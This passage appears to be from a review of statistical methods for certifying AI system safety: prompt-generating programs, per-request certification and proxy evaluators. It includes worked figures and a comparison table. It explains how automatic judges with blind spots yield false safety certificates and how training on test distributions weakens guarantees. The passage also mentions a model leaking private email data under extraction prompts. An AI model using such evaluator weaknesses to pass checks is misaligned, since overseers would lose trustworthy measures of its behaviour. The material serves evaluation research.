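Its main published results show models failing. Qwen-VL gave safe advice at most 10% of the time in the rainy right-turn scenes described earlier. Qwen-3 4B, a small language model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on prompts designed to extract it. For the email test, Chaudhary and colleagues sampled prompts at random and used Beaver, a program that calculates guaranteed bounds over all the outputs a model could give to one prompt.

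Showing that a system is this bad takes few trials. At 95% confidence, 36 unsafe answers in a row would show that the safe rate is below 10%. The same two-sided method needs 3,688 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The published results are therefore good grounds for rejecting a model, but they don't show that anyone has used Lumos to certify a very low failure rate.

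It is harder to establish that the written distribution resembles real use. PrimeKG, a medical knowledge graph that Chaudhary and colleagues give as an example, contains about 17,000 diseases. Suppose a model gets 1% of questions wrong on the 100 most common diseases and 20% wrong on the rest. If the program picks diseases with equal probability, the failure rate in the test is 19.9%. If 90% of a clinic's questions concern the common diseases, the model's failure rate there is 2.9%. A model that did worse on common diseases than on the rest would have a lower failure rate in the test than in the clinic.

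Writing the distribution as a program lets a certifier draw fresh prompts for every test. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) warns that with a fixed test set, nobody could rule out some information from it leaking into training. A developer could still train on prompts from a Lumos program. The certificate would remain correct for new prompts from that program, but it might be a worse guide to the system's behavior on anything else.

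Chaudhary and colleagues report that leading language models can write correct Lumos programs without examples. This makes a specification less work to write, but a program that runs correctly can still draw a mix of prompts that differs from what users send. A buyer should ask for the mix to be compared with logs or other evidence of real use.

### Certifying one request at a time

A population failure rate tells a user little about the request they have just made. Mohandas tries to certify each request as it arrives by sampling several answers to it. After n answers, the program calculates a margin of

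√[ln(2 × log₂(2n) / 0.05) / (2n)]

The program certifies a request once the observed failure rate plus the margin is no higher than the limit, and refuses it if the observed rate minus the margin is above the limit. After certifying a request, the program generates one more answer and gives it to the user.

Limits stricter than the 40% in Mohandas's experiments quickly become expensive. The costs below use the summarizer's earlier prices, with 10.5 cents to produce and automatically judge each answer:

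| Limit on p(x) | Clean answers needed under this rule | Clean answers in a fixed zero-failure test | Cost of this rule per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17 | 6 | $1.79 |
| 10% | 296 | 29 | $31 |
| 1% | about 32,300 | 299 | $3,400 |

The method has one advantage over a population certificate. On system B, it would refuse the 1% of requests that always fail, as long as the judge recognized those failures. Mohandas notes that the answers must be independent, which they may not be at very low temperatures.

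Mohandas used an automatic judge and acknowledges that it may be imperfect. If the judge misses half of all failures, a certified limit of 40% allows a true failure rate of 80%. The paper doesn't give the number of questions tested. Mohandas reports no failures among the released answers and attributes this to the method's construction, but a 40% limit would allow two in five released answers to be wrong.

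The judge checks every answer except the one that is released. Suppose answers to a request fail 10% of the time, and the judge rejects 80% of failures and no correct answers. Mohandas's program would probably certify the request and release a new answer with a 10% chance of being wrong. Releasing the first answer that the judge accepts would reduce that chance to about 2.2% and require only 1.1 answers on average. Checking the answer that the user will receive is safer here and takes less computation, although it does not certify a failure rate for the request.

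### Certificates built on proxy data

Each of these schemes relies on a stand-in for real failures or real use, such as a confidence score, a program that writes prompts or an automatic judge. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* examines a similar problem in methods that train a model to meet a safety limit with stated confidence. It finds that learned evaluators and inferred feedback can create dependencies that invalidate the guarantee, and derives conditions that restore it.

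*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a training method that chooses a candidate model with one part of the data and uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on the model's expected harm. If the bound is too high, the method returns no model. Splitting the data keeps the final test separate from the choice of model. But if a learned evaluator supplies the harm scores, a mistake in the evaluator can affect every score in both parts.

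Suppose one evaluator in five comes out of training with a blind spot that hides nearly all of a system's failures. A system exactly at the limit passes a 95% test 5% of the time with a good evaluator, but almost always with a bad one. The overall chance of a false certificate is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%

Testing more prompts does not fix this, because the same evaluator judges them all. *Towards Statistical Verification of Fairness in Agentic Alignment* raises the same concern about fairness guarantees when an evaluator's feedback differs from the truth.

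When a dataset stands in for a real one, *ProxyGuard* (2026) requires the final audit sample to be independent of everything used to build, calibrate or tune the stand-in. For the summarizer, the 50 known errors used to measure the judge's sensitivity therefore can't be the ones its developers used to improve the judge's instructions. Physicians must also label those errors, because labels from the same judge would repeat its mistakes even on an independent sample.

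| | Levy and Perl | Chaudhary and colleagues | Mohandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | One random change to an input | One prompt or conversation | One answer to a fixed prompt |
| Inputs covered | Permitted changes around sampled inputs | Whatever the program can draw | That prompt only |
| Main assumptions | Scores follow a normal curve | Prompts match use and the judge is right | Answers are independent and the judge is right |
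| Number certified | Average chance of a confident error | Range for the success rate | Whether p(x) is below a limit |
| Evidence | Within one point of exact failure rates of 10.6% to 95%, but no braking result | Qwen-VL safe at most 10% of the time, Qwen-3 4B leaks at least 24% of the time | At a 40% limit, certified all easy, half of medium and no hard questions |
| What a buyer may conclude | Which classifier copes better with small changes, but not that failures are very rare | Whether a system meets a limit on the written distribution, given enough trials | Which requests to refuse, but not that a released answer is right |
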